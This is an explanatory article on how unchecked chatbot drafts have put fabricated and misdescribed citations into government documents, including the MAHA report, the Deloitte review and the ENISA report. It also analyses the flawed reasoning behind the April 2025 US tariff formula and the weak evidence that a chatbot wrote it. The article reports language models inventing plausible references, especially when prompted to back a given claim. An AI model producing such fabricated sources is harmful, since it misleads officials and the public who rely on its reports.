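# How unchecked language-model drafts carry errors into public policy

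## What does it mean for an unchecked model draft to become policy?

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. It writes fluent answers to whatever a person types, but the answers may be false. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a language model with a conversational interface. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, officials and their consultants have begun to use these systems to find and summarise evidence and draft documents. Some of the results have been embarrassing. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) recounts how, between May 2025 and April 2026, the White House, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the South African government all published official documents with faulty or non-existent sources.

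A model draft is unchecked if nobody compared its claims with their sources or tested whether its conclusions follow before a person with authority signed it. Somebody nearly always reads a government document before it goes out, so a draft can be read and still be unchecked in this sense. "Policy" here includes binding rules and also the strategies, commissioned reviews and assessments that officials later act on.

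### How a language model writes

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a short Stellenbosch University guide for policymakers, describes how a language model generates an answer. The model splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. It uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can produce different answers.

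A model's probabilities come from patterns in its training text. The words "a 2019 study found that" usually precede a finding there, often one with a percentage, so the model is likely to supply one whether or not the study exists. References follow an even more regular pattern of surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages. Fourie and colleagues compare a model to a calculator, but one that returns a plausible continuation instead of the correct number.

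A language model's fluency is no sign that what it writes is true, because it produces true and false sentences by the same calculation and with the same polish. Readers have learned from human writers to take polish as weak evidence of knowledge, since a person who gets the terminology and the journal format right has usually read something in the field. Connecting a model to a search engine reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models given real search results still made up between 3 and 13 per cent of the web addresses they gave.

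### From evidence to signature

US federal regulation is a convenient example of how a policy document is written, because agencies have published the steps. Dudley's *Engaging in Regulation* lists six: scoping and drafting, review by other parts of government, public comment, revision, a final review, and publication.

Agencies begin by gathering evidence, partly through "unstructured processes and informal conversations", according to the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013). They may also ask the public for information in an early notice. The Center for Effective Government notes that outside consultants do some of the data collection. An agency can therefore receive a summary of the evidence without knowing how the consultant produced it.

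The agency then drafts the rule. In a flow chart from OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, staff prepare feasibility and economic analyses, write the proposed text and its preamble, and send the health, risk and economic analyses to peer reviewers. The draft then goes through clearance, the series of internal reviews and signatures that a government document needs before publication. Next it goes to the White House budget office. The Congressional Research Service explains that an executive order requires agencies to send "significant" rules to a unit of that office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs.

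After the agency publishes the proposal, the public has at least 30 days to comment. According to *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a guide from the firearms regulator ATF, the agency then reads the comments, redrafts the text, and approves it internally a second time. The White House unit reviews the final draft before publication. People who object to the rule can then sue. Beveridge & Diamond's *Following the Yellow Brick Road* (2018) lists the "arbitrary and capricious" test among the grounds of judicial review. Under this test, a court sets aside an agency decision that is unreasonable or unexplained.

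Many people read a binding rule, but a strategy, a commissioned review or a health assessment can go from draft to clearance to a government website, often with no comment period and no prospect of a lawsuit. Outsiders have found invented sources mostly in these less scrutinized documents.

A model can enter at several points. Fourie and colleagues divide policymaking into four functions, and a model does something different in each:

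- In collecting information, it searches more text than a team could read, including existing policies, parliamentary debates and the views of citizens. The danger is a source that does not exist.
- In interpreting, it compares and analyses what the search brought back, and may misread a study.
- In synthesising, it looks for patterns across many documents and produces a first overall view for experts to question. If no expert questions it, an accidental omission becomes the official picture.
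- In drafting, where the three think models are perhaps most capable, it turns notes into clean prose or rewrites a text for another audience.

These functions overlap in practice. An official who asks a chatbot to add references to a paragraph they have already written is collecting evidence after making the claim, though they think of it as drafting. This request seems especially risky. In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025), AI researcher Oren Etzioni says that models often make up a reference when they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point".

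The earlier someone uses a model in preparing a document, the harder its use is to notice. The people who clear the document see only the finished text, so they don't know what someone typed into a chatbot three months earlier or whether anyone opened the papers the chatbot listed.

### Three kinds of error

It helps to separate three things that can go wrong. The examples are invented.

- A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. Example: a transport plan cites "Hollis and Adeyemi (2020), Night buses and hospital admissions in mid-sized towns", and nobody ever wrote such an article.
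- An unsupporting citation is a reference to a real work that does not say what the document cites it for. Example: a ministry claims that free school breakfasts raise test scores and cites a genuine study that measured only attendance.
- A reasoning error is a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, even if every figure and source is real. Example: "Regions with more job centres have higher unemployment, so closing job centres will reduce unemployment."

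One document can contain several kinds of error. In May 2025, the US health secretary issued the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found at least seven bad citations in it. Four were to papers that do not exist, and three misdescribed real papers.

Fabricated citations are by far the easiest errors to prove. Tuquero gives the example of a supposed article on adolescents' mental health. A search for the title found nothing, the article's permanent link led to an error page, and a different article by different authors appeared at the cited place in the journal issue. Checking this takes a few minutes, requires no medical knowledge, and gives a nearly yes-or-no answer.

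A dead link may only mean that somebody reorganised a website, and a missing author may be a slip. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for software that checks references, therefore defines a fake reference as one that looks plausible but matches no authoritative record on its essential details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, is stricter. Its researchers counted a reference only if repeated manual searches failed and some of its details were verifiably false. Many fakes are also partly true. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. Two thirds were entirely invented, and 27 had some of their details corrupted. A suspicious reader can still settle nearly all such cases without leaving their desk.

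Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer than checking whether it exists, because somebody has to read the source and judge. Often the best judge is the person who did the research. The MAHA report put a figure on the overprescription of asthma drugs and credited it to a non-existent article by Harold Farber, a real lung specialist. Farber told NOTUS that the claim was an "overgeneralization" of his research, which few reviewers would have known.

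Reasoning errors are the easiest to miss. Every link works and every number matches its source, so a person who checks all the footnotes will pass the document. To find the error, a reader has to know the subject and rebuild the argument. Even then, the agency can dispute the finding, which it cannot do when a search fails to find a cited source. The formula behind the US tariffs of April 2025 is an example of flawed reasoning in official policy, though people have alleged, but not shown, that a chatbot produced it.

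Most known cases of model error in government involve fabricated citations. This probably reflects what journalists and academics can check more than what models get wrong most often. There is little basis for concluding that reasoning errors from models are either rare or common in official documents.

### Grades of evidence that a model was involved

An error does not prove that a model made it, because people garbled references, and occasionally invented them, long before chatbots. The evidence for model use, from strongest to weakest, is an admission, a technical trace, a pattern of errors, and a resemblance to model output.

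An admission is the strongest evidence, but an organisation can admit that it used a model without admitting that the model caused the errors. The consultancy Deloitte wrote a 237-page review for Australia's employment department, and Chris Rudge, a Sydney academic, told the media that it was full of fabricated references. The revised version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, as Fortune (2025) reported. For Rudge, this turned "a strong hypothesis" into certainty, according to Torre News' *Deloitte caught filing $290k government report with AI errors*, which quotes him from the Australian Financial Review. Cyber Daily pointed out at the time that Deloitte had confirmed using the model but not that it caused the errors. That confirmation came in an email to Australia's finance department, quoted in iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*,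 which said the tools "had resulted in inaccurate outputs".

Other admissions are narrower. Researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. ENISA conceded human errors and said that it had let AI make "minor editorial revisions", according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. That may be a full account, since a model asked to tidy footnotes can alter their links, or it may understate what happened. The change log in the corrected version of Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, doesn't settle this, because its only two entries read "References edited". In South Africa, the responsible minister called unverified AI citations the "most plausible explanation" for the invented sources in his department's draft AI policy. The minister was well placed to make that inference,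 but it is slightly weaker evidence than a statement from the person who used the model.

A technical trace is something the software itself left in the file. Some web addresses in the MAHA report contained the string "oaicite", which ChatGPT users have seen in their own output. The Washington Post, in a story the Daily Herald carried, called it a definitive sign that someone had used AI to collect the research. This seems right for the references, but the string does not show who used the model or whether the model also wrote the argument around them. The White House attributed the errors to "formatting issues" and referred the question about AI to the health department.

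Sometimes a draft contains no direct trace of a model, only a pattern of mistakes that models make and people mostly don't. One of ENISA's dead links was to a supposed Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, and its address contained the name APT29, although Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. A person copying the address from a browser would be very unlikely to make this mistake, but a model generating a plausible address could. One such link is some evidence that a model was used, and a couple of dozen wrong footnotes in the same report are considerably stronger evidence. Still, a pattern only makes model use more likely, and the errors could turn out to have an innocent explanation.

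Mere resemblance means that the prose reads as if a model wrote it. It is the weakest grade of evidence about any single document, though it can be informative about thousands of them. In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) counted unspaced em dashes, which readers associate with chatbots, in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. Their density held steady from 2021 to 2024, then roughly doubled in 2025. Czuma says that this cannot identify the author of any one release, and that staff turnover after the 2024 election may explain part of the rise.

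Software detectors identify model-written text better than dashes do. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on older texts from the British and Swedish parliaments and on model-written imitations of them. In the latest period it flagged 2.1 per cent of British statements and 6.5 per cent of Swedish motions. None of the texts disclosed any use of a model. On whole texts, the classifier raised only one false alarm in each country in the period before chatbots were public.

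The results change when the classifier looks for single model-written paragraphs, which is closer to what an accuser would want. It flagged 2.4 per cent of British statements from 2021, when almost certainly nobody was using a model, and 6.1 per cent of those from 2024. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about two in five of the statements flagged for 2024 were flagged by mistake.

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) used a commercial detector to look for model writing in 3,068 US and Chinese government documents. The detector's maker provided some of the funding. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of model writing, but the US rulemaking documents in the sample, all of them about AI, did not. Atkinson and O'Bryan ask for corroboration before anyone makes confident claims about a single document, which seems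 right. A detector score also doesn't measure whether the text is correct.

### High-stakes documents

Most errors in most government documents do little harm. A document is high-stakes if it moves money, binds people, or serves as a basis for other decisions. A tariff schedule both moves money and binds people. A safety regulation binds employers, who must spend money to comply.

Reliance is easier to overlook because a document that policymakers rely on may have no legal force. Deloitte's Australian review examined a computer system that automatically penalizes people on welfare. The review was not binding, but a government commissions such a review to decide what to do about the system. The MAHA report likewise described itself as a "common scientific basis" for health policy. If later documents cite it, they also rely on its sources, and the people who write them have less reason to check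 those sources because the citation is to a government publication.

The most alarming case so far is also among the least well documented. In September 2026 CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that US forces had begun an operation in the spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. They believed it was carrying material for nuclear weapons. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, that belief came from an intelligence report written with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake. Unnamed sources rank well below an official admission on the scale above, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

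## What was wrong with the reasoning behind the April 2025 US tariffs?

On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump declared a national emergency over the US trade deficit and announced new tariffs, or taxes on imports, of 10 to 50 per cent for almost every country. He called the tariffs "reciprocal" and described each as half the rate that the other country imposed on the United States through tariffs and other trade barriers. The Office of the United States Trade Representative published the formula behind the rates in a short technical note, *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*.

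The note uses real trade figures and cites real economics papers, but its reasoning contains all of its errors. Nobody has shown that a chatbot proposed the formula, and the errors are the same whether or not one did.

### How the formula works

The office wanted to find the tariff that would bring the US bilateral trade deficit with each country to zero. A bilateral trade deficit is the amount by which one country's imports from another exceed its exports to it. The calculation uses these quantities:

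- m is the value of US imports from the country, and x is the value of US exports to it.
- Δτ (delta tau) is the change in the US tariff on that country's goods.
- φ (phi) is the pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in a price. Here the price is what importers pay at the border, including the tariff.
- ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of import demand, the percentage change in imports when import prices rise by 1 per cent. It is negative because people buy less of something when it costs more.

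A tariff increase of Δτ raises import prices by φ × Δτ. The higher prices then change imports by ε × φ × Δτ × m, which is a negative number. For trade to balance, the imports that remain must equal exports:

m + (ε × φ × Δτ × m) = x

Solving for the tariff gives the office's formula:

Δτ = (x − m) / (ε × φ × m)

The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so they cancel, and the tariff is just the deficit divided by imports. (By the office's own definition, ε should have been −4, but the missing minus sign didn't affect the published rates.)

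In 2024, for example, the United States imported about $28 billion of goods from Indonesia and ran a deficit of $17.9 billion with it. Dividing the deficit by the imports gives 64 per cent. Under the office's assumptions, a 64 per cent tariff would raise import prices by 16 per cent, and the higher prices would cut imports by 64 per cent, or $17.9 billion. That would leave about $10.1 billion of imports, the same as US exports to Indonesia. Trump then halved the rate to 32 per cent.

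The note does not mention the halving. By the formula's logic, half the tariff closes half the deficit, so the announced rates would not have balanced trade even if the rest of the calculation had been right. The office gave little more justification for the 10 per cent floor, remarking only that minimum rates might be needed to keep rates from varying too much and to stop exporters from routing goods through low-tariff countries.

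In *Trump's Reciprocal Tariff Calculations Are Nonsense, Will Punish Mutually Beneficial Trade*, Cole compared the announced rates with 2024 trade figures for ten trading partners. The simple formula reproduces all ten rates, apart from some rounding. Vietnam sold the United States $136.6 billion of goods and bought $13.1 billion, so the US deficit was 90 per cent of its imports from Vietnam, and the tariff was about half that, at 46 per cent. Britain still faced a 10 per cent tariff, although it bought more from the United States than it sold there.

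### A trade deficit taken for a trade barrier

The office assumed that persistent deficits come from "a combination of tariff and non-tariff factors that prevent trade from balancing". Cole points out that this is trivially true, since everything is either a tariff or a non-tariff factor. The assumption justifies a retaliatory tariff only if the non-tariff factors are mostly unfair policies, and the office gave no evidence that they are. It wrote that working out the effects of tens of thousands of individual policies would be "complex, if not impossible", and used the deficit as a proxy for their combined effect.

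The US trade deficit with a country is a poor stand-in for that country's trade barriers. Singapore has a relatively open economy and Brazil uses tariffs much more, yet both got the 10 per cent rate because the United States sells each of them more goods than it buys. Vietnam got one of the highest rates even though it had tried to make its policies more agreeable to Washington.

Cole gives an example of how large trade imbalances can arise without any barriers. In the example, Tropical Country has spare sugar and needs wheat, Farm Country has spare wheat and needs lumber, and Forest Country has spare lumber and needs sugar. Each buys what it needs from one neighbour and sells its surplus to the other, and each sale is worth $100 million. Every country's trade balances overall, but Tropical Country buys $100 million of wheat from Farm Country and sells it nothing. If Tropical Country's officials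 used the US formula, they would conclude that Farm Country charges them a tariff of 100 per cent.

The US trade deficit with Indonesia is probably much like this example. Indonesia's climate suits rubber, palm oil, coffee and spices, which grow in few parts of the United States. Americans need British goods less because they make close substitutes at home. Even if Indonesia abolished every tariff and regulation, it could still expect to sell Americans a lot of coffee.

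The office also argued that the core premise of most trade models is wrong, because they predict that trade will balance over time and the United States has run overall deficits for five decades. But those deficits are with the whole world, whereas the formula concerns the US balance with each country separately.

Ignatenko, Lashkaripour and colleagues (2025) proved in *Making America Great Again* that, in a standard kind of trade model, trade balances between every pair of countries only if no country has an overall deficit or surplus and trade barriers are the same in both directions. Those conditions also guarantee balance, which makes the model more favorable to the office's inference than Cole's example, but the inference still fails. A country with an overall deficit must have a deficit with at least some partners, however fairly they treat it. Since the United States has a large overall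 deficit, its deficit with Indonesia doesn't show whether Indonesia's barriers are higher than America's.

### "Tariffs charged to the USA"

When it announced the tariffs, the White House labelled the formula's results "tariffs charged to the USA including currency manipulation and trade barriers", so Indonesia's 64 per cent looked like a rate Indonesia charged the United States. The formula measures neither tariffs nor non-tariff barriers, although Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* quotes the White House as insisting that "we literally calculated tariff and non tariff barriers".

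Even if Indonesian barriers had caused the whole deficit, the 64 per cent would be the American tariff needed to offset those barriers, not the size of the barriers themselves. To estimate the barriers, the office would have needed to know how strongly Indonesian buyers respond to the price of American goods, but the formula includes only how strongly American buyers respond to the price of Indonesian goods.

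The label matters because it made the halving look generous. A US tariff of 32 per cent is a discount if Indonesia charges 64 per cent, but not if the 64 per cent is only a ratio of two trade figures.

### Effects and trade left out

In the derivation, exports stay fixed while the tariff cuts imports. The office said it assumed that "exchange rate and general equilibrium effects", meaning the effects on currencies, wages and prices across the whole economy, were small enough to ignore. It gave no reason for this.

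The indirect effects of tariffs are unlikely to be small when a country taxes nearly all of its imports at once. When Americans buy less from abroad, they need less foreign currency, so the dollar tends to rise. A stronger dollar makes American exports more expensive for foreigners, who buy fewer of them, and makes imports cheaper, which undoes some of the tariff's effect. Other countries may also retaliate with their own tariffs. Cole argues that for these reasons tariffs usually reduce exports along with imports, and so tend not to close an overall trade deficit.

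Ignatenko and colleagues' main simulation of the April tariffs assumed no retaliation. In it, US imports fell by 44 per cent as a share of the economy, but exports fell by 53 per cent, and the trade deficit shrank by only 18 per cent. Across the different versions of their model, it shrank by about 11 to 19 per cent. By the office's reasoning, the halved rates should have closed about half of the deficit with each country they applied to.

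They warn that their deficit figures should be read with caution, since the model takes much of the deficit as given. Other research they cite finds effects ranging from small to nearly double their own, though even the largest is less than half.

The calculation also counts only trade in goods. Cole sees no good reason to leave out what foreigners pay American companies for services such as aircraft repair, software licences and the use of restaurant brands. Including services would lower the computed tariff on any country that buys more of them from the United States than it sells there.

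Even the goods figures can mislead, because trade statistics assign a product's full value to one country. A battery made in Taiwan may contain costly minerals from elsewhere, but its whole price counts toward the US deficit with Taiwan.

### The wrong kind of pass-through

The errors described so far concern what the formula means. The formula also contains an error that even someone who accepted the approach would have to correct.

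The office defined φ as the pass-through from tariffs to import prices, but justified its value of 0.25 by writing that tariffs on China had shown low pass-through to retail prices, which are what shoppers pay in stores. It cited a 2021 study by the economist Alberto Cavallo and colleagues, which found that tariffs "passed through almost fully to US import prices", with a pass-through of 0.945, and had more mixed results for retail prices. Economists Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger spotted the mismatch within two days and described it in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), a blog post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

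An invented example shows how both findings can be true. A store imports a shirt for $10 and sells it for $40, with the difference covering rent, wages and profit. The government imposes a 10 per cent tariff. The store now pays $11, so the import price has risen by 10 per cent and the pass-through to import prices is 1. If the store adds the extra dollar to the price tag, the retail price rises by 2.5 per cent, to $41, and the pass-through to retail prices is 0.25.

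The formula multiplies the pass-through by an elasticity, and both numbers have to refer to the same price. An elasticity of 4 with respect to import prices means that a 10 per cent rise at the border cuts imports by 40 per cent. In the shirt example, that rise adds only 2.5 per cent to the retail price, so the elasticity with respect to retail prices is 16. The product is 4 whether both numbers refer to import prices (4 × 1) or retail prices (16 × 0.25). The office multiplied the import-price elasticity of 4 by the retail-price pass-through of 0.25 and got 1.

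Replacing 0.25 with 0.945 raises the product of the two parameters to 3.78, which cuts every computed tariff to roughly a quarter of its former size. Indonesia's falls from 64 per cent to 17 per cent. Half of that is about 8.5 per cent, so the 10 per cent floor applies. Corinth and Veuger recalculated the rates for all 57 trading partners that had received more than 10 per cent. Lesotho's rate, which had been the highest, fell from 50 per cent to 13.2 per cent. Only 12 of the 57 stayed above the floor.

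Corinth and Veuger changed only one number in the formula, which they believe has no basis in economics or trade law, so their corrected figures are not estimates of the right tariffs.

The formula also uses a shortcut that makes the tariff for a large deficit too low, which works against the pass-through error. An elasticity describes the effect of a small price change, but the formula applies it in the same proportion to large ones. If each 1 per cent price rise instead cuts the remaining imports by about 4 per cent, later rises remove less than earlier ones, so closing a large deficit takes a higher tariff. For Indonesia, allowing for both this and the correct pass-through gives a rate of about 15 per cent after halving, which is above the floor but less than half of the announced 32 per cent.

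### The official defence

The day after the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the formula on CNBC, saying that the government had "huge staffs of economists" who had been studying the subject for years, Axios reported. That may be true, but it is not an answer to any particular objection.

An anonymous White House official gave a more detailed reply on 8 April, while senior officials were crediting the formula to one another. Corinth and Veuger quote the reply in AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025). The official argued that retail prices are the right ones to use, because nobody chooses between a BMW and a Chevy on the basis of wholesale prices. The official also argued that the office had been cautious in its choice of elasticity, since a value of 2 might have been more reasonable than 4 and would have made the tariffs twice as large.

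The remark about car buyers is correct but doesn't justify the calculation. A formula based on retail prices needs an elasticity with respect to retail prices, and the office used one for import prices. Corinth and Veuger answered that the note itself defines φ in terms of import prices. The official was in effect defending a different formula from the one the government had published.

The point about elasticity has more merit. According to the note, recent evidence puts the long-run value near 2, and a lower elasticity does raise the tariff, but not by enough to offset the pass-through error. The table shows the announced rates recalculated with the correct pass-through, first with the office's elasticity of 4 and then with the official's preferred value of 2. The figures in the last column use AEI's method.

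| Trading partner | Deficit ÷ imports | Announced tariff | With pass-through of 0.945 | With 0.945 and an elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | 99% | 50% | 13.2% | 26.5% |
| Vietnam | 90% | 46% | 12.2% | 24.3% |
| China | 67% | 34% | 10% (floor) | 18.0% |
| Indonesia | 64% | 32% | 10% (floor) | 16.9% |
| European Union | 39% | 20% | 10% (floor) | 10.6% |

The White House replied that a different assumption would have doubled the tariffs, but even under that assumption, the rates come out at little more than half of those announced. Corinth and Veuger responded that if officials could just as easily have picked a number that doubled every tariff, their approach was very weakly grounded.

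Brent Neiman, who co-wrote the 2021 study, said in the New York Times that the office should have used a value close to 95 per cent, and that the tariffs would then have been "as little as one-fourth of what they are". He may not be the best judge of everything that follows from the study, but he is well placed to know which of its figures refers to import prices.

### What tariff would a trade model recommend?

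Someone could think the formula was bad and still support large tariffs. Ignatenko and colleagues looked for the tariffs that would most benefit the United States if no other country retaliated. They took their elasticity and pass-through values from research the trade office had cited, and one of the four researchers, Ina Simonovska, had co-written the source for the elasticity. Their disagreement with the trade office is therefore mostly about reasoning rather than data.

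In one trade model, the best US tariff is about 19 per cent for every country. When a big economy like the US buys less from abroad, its wages rise relative to foreign wages, so an hour of American work buys more imports. The best rate depends on how strongly buyers respond to prices, how much of the tariff is passed on in prices, and the country's overall trade deficit, but not on its deficit with any one country.

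In this model, the April tariffs raise US welfare by 1.1 per cent if nobody retaliates and the government uses the revenue to cut income taxes. Welfare here measures how well off people are after allowing for the work they do. The uniform tariff raises it more, by 1.8 per cent. If the government instead hands the revenue back in equal payments, the gain from the April tariffs disappears.

If other countries retaliate with matching tariffs, the US loses instead of gaining. Its welfare falls by 0.4 per cent in the basic model, and by 3.4 per cent in a version where American companies also use imported parts and materials. Without retaliation, the best uniform tariff in that version is 12.5 per cent, lower than in the basic model.

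These long-run results come from a simplified model, so their decimal places deserve little weight. They leave out the costs of reorganising supply chains and of uncertainty about future tariffs, so Ignatenko and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on the harm. The finding that bilateral deficits are irrelevant is more robust than the 19 per cent figure, because it follows from the structure of the model rather than the exact numbers fed into it.

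### What happened to the tariffs in court

On 9 April 2025 Trump cut the formula's rates to 10 per cent for 90 days for every country except China. He had raised China's rate from 34 to 84 per cent the day before, and now raised it to 125 per cent. The formula as announced cannot produce a rate of 84 or 125 per cent, because its highest possible rate for a country that sells to the United States is 50 per cent.

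Small businesses and a dozen states sued, arguing mainly that Trump lacked the power to impose the tariffs. The US Constitution gives that power to Congress, and Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports during a national emergency. The law does not mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them.

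The Court of International Trade ruled on 28 May 2025 that the president's orders went beyond what the law allowed, according to *Court of International Trade Blocks IEEPA Tariffs* (2025). The Federal Circuit appeals court agreed in August, by seven judges to four, in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025). The tariffs stayed in force during the appeals because the lower courts had paused their rulings, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains.

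The U.S. Supreme Court made the final decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) on 20 February 2026, ruling by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs. The majority reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, and that when Congress gives a president power over tariffs, it does so explicitly and with limits. Three of the six added that courts should demand especially clear wording before accepting that Congress has handed over so large a power. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. The three dissenters thought that tariffs are one way a president may regulate imports.

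The Supreme Court's ruling did not depend on the formula. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court claimed "no special competence in matters of economics". The same ruling struck down separate tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, which Trump had justified by drug trafficking and which had nothing to do with trade balances. The April tariffs would have been struck down even if the calculation had been correct. If Congress had clearly granted the power to impose them, they would probably have survived this challenge despite the errors.

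Customs officers stopped collecting the tariffs on 24 February, according to Anadolu Agency's *Why Trump's temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next*. Trump had already replaced them with a 10 per cent tariff under a different law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs to deal with "balance-of-payments deficits". The dispute over this tariff was closer to economics. Mondaq's *Latest Tariffs Struck Down By Court Of International Trade* describes a ruling of 7 May 2026 in which two of three judges found, based on the law's wording and history, that the government had wrongly treated a trade deficit as a balance-of-payments deficit. Their order protected only two businesses and the state of Washington, and the tariff was already due to expire in July.

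For a longer-lasting replacement, the administration turned to Section 301 of the same act. *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that trade lawyers expected this to succeed. Section 301 applies to countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". Before using it, the trade office has to investigate, consult the country and publish its findings. Officials must therefore examine a country's actual trade practices, which the April formula had let them skip.

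The government also has to refund all the tariffs it imposed under the emergency law, including the drug-related ones. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the total at $166 billion, owed to more than 330,000 importers. Importers had received more than $115 billion by August 2026, but thousands, many of them small businesses, were still waiting in November. On 8 October, the trade court allowed a class action on behalf of all importers. The government argues that only those who sued should get refunds, and Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports that it has asked the appeals court to rule that a refund order covering everyone is unlawful. The government has until 9 December to respond to the importers' latest request for payment.

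## Did a chatbot produce the tariff formula?

Nobody outside the administration knows whether a chatbot produced the tariff formula, and the public evidence that one did is weak. It consists of chatbot answers that resemble the formula, collected after the White House announced its rates. No official has admitted to using a chatbot, and nobody has reported a technical trace like the one in the MAHA report's web addresses. Reporters' accounts of how Trump chose the formula don't mention a chatbot either.

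### What people asked the chatbots

On the evening of 2 April, the journalist James Surowiecki posted on X that the White House's figure for each country was just the US trade deficit with that country divided by US imports from it. Confino (2025), in *Trump’s tariff numbers appear to have been calculated through a simple math*, reported the next day that this calculation reproduced the White House's figure for every country on the list.

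Other X users began asking chatbots how to set tariffs. Jordan Fish, a cryptocurrency trader known as Cobie, asked ChatGPT for an "easy way" to calculate tariffs that would put the United States "on even playing fields when it comes to trade deficit". He added, "Set a minimum of ten percent." ChatGPT's answer divided the trade deficit by total imports, according to Tangermann's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*.

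Rohit Krishnan, another X user, asked nearly the same question but left out the minimum. The Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* (2025) quotes his claim that two OpenAI models, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok "all give the same answer". Krishnan thought the tariffs might be the first large-scale use of AI in geopolitics.

Dawn's *Trump’s new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT’s* (2025) describes how the technology site The Verge then ran its own test on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In one prompt, The Verge used the government's language to ask for an easy way to calculate tariffs "with the goal of driving bilateral trade deficits to zero". All four chatbots gave the same basic method, and Grok and Claude also proposed halving the result. When The Verge asked for a 10 per cent baseline, the answers differed on whether to add it to the rest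 of the tariff.

In *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations*, a reporter for the trade publication Computing left out the word "easy" and asked ChatGPT for "a specific calculation" to even the playing field. ChatGPT again presented the deficit as a tariff, and its figures for China, the European Union and Cambodia were close to those on Trump's chart.

All these prompts started from the premise that trade deficits should be corrected with tariffs. None was a question about how to measure another country's trade barriers, which is what the White House said it had done. With the goal already set and an easy method requested, a chatbot has little left to decide.

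Several answers also came with warnings. ChatGPT's reply to Krishnan called the method "straightforward (if naïve)", and its reply to Fish listed things the method leaves out, including elasticities and retaliation. Grok's reply to the same prompt mentioned exchange rates and higher costs for American consumers. Gemini gave The Verge a page of reasons the approach could backfire. If an official took the formula from a chatbot, they probably ignored a warning that it was crude.

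### How close was the match?

Krishnan's claim of the "same answer" is too strong. The Claude reply that the Washington Examiner reproduces divides the deficit by total trade (imports plus exports). So does a ChatGPT reply in a post that Tangermann attributes to Wojtek Kopczuk, the editor of the *Journal of Public Economics*. The post began "Confirmed" and said the reply was what "the dumbest kid in the class would do", but the formula in that reply does not produce the White House's numbers.

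Indonesia shows the difference. Its total goods trade with the United States was about $38.1 billion, of which $28 billion was US imports:

- Deficit ÷ imports = 17.9 / 28 = 64 per cent, the figure on the chart.
- Deficit ÷ total trade = 17.9 / 38.1 = 47 per cent.

After halving, the total-trade method gives Indonesia a tariff of about 23 per cent instead of 32. The two methods nearly agree when trade runs almost entirely one way, as with Vietnam (90 and 82 per cent before halving), but diverge when trade is more balanced, as with the European Union (39 and 24 per cent). The total-trade method would have produced a visibly different chart, so those replies count against the allegation.

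Other replies did match. The halving in The Verge's test is the most striking similarity, because the algebra doesn't require it. However, Trump's chart had already shown two columns of numbers, one about half of the other. The halving also has a political explanation. The New York Post's *It’s Still A ‘mystery’ Who Came Up With President Trump’s ‘Liberation Day’* (2025) reports that an official told reporters on a call on the day of the announcement that the United States would not apply the full rate because "the president is lenient". Half is the obvious choice for looking lenient. The 10 per cent minimum in Fish's test is not evidence either way, because he put it in the prompt.

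### Why answers collected afterwards prove little

A chatbot that can search the web could have found Surowiecki's post, or news stories about it, and repeated the formula. The published accounts of these tests don't say whether search was on. In Computing's session, ChatGPT took its trade figure for China from Statista, a commercial data site, which suggests it was searching the web.

The testers also knew what answer they were looking for. A chatbot's output is partly random, and the testers had more reason to post a reply that matched the White House formula than one that didn't. No one can tell from a handful of screenshots how often the chatbots gave the formula.

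A better test would use model versions fully trained before 2 April 2025, with web search off. The tester would run many wordings of the prompt, including some that don't mention deficits, many times each, and count how many answers matched the tariff formula. Nobody appears to have published a test like this. It would have been easy to run in April 2025, but it gets harder as companies withdraw old models.

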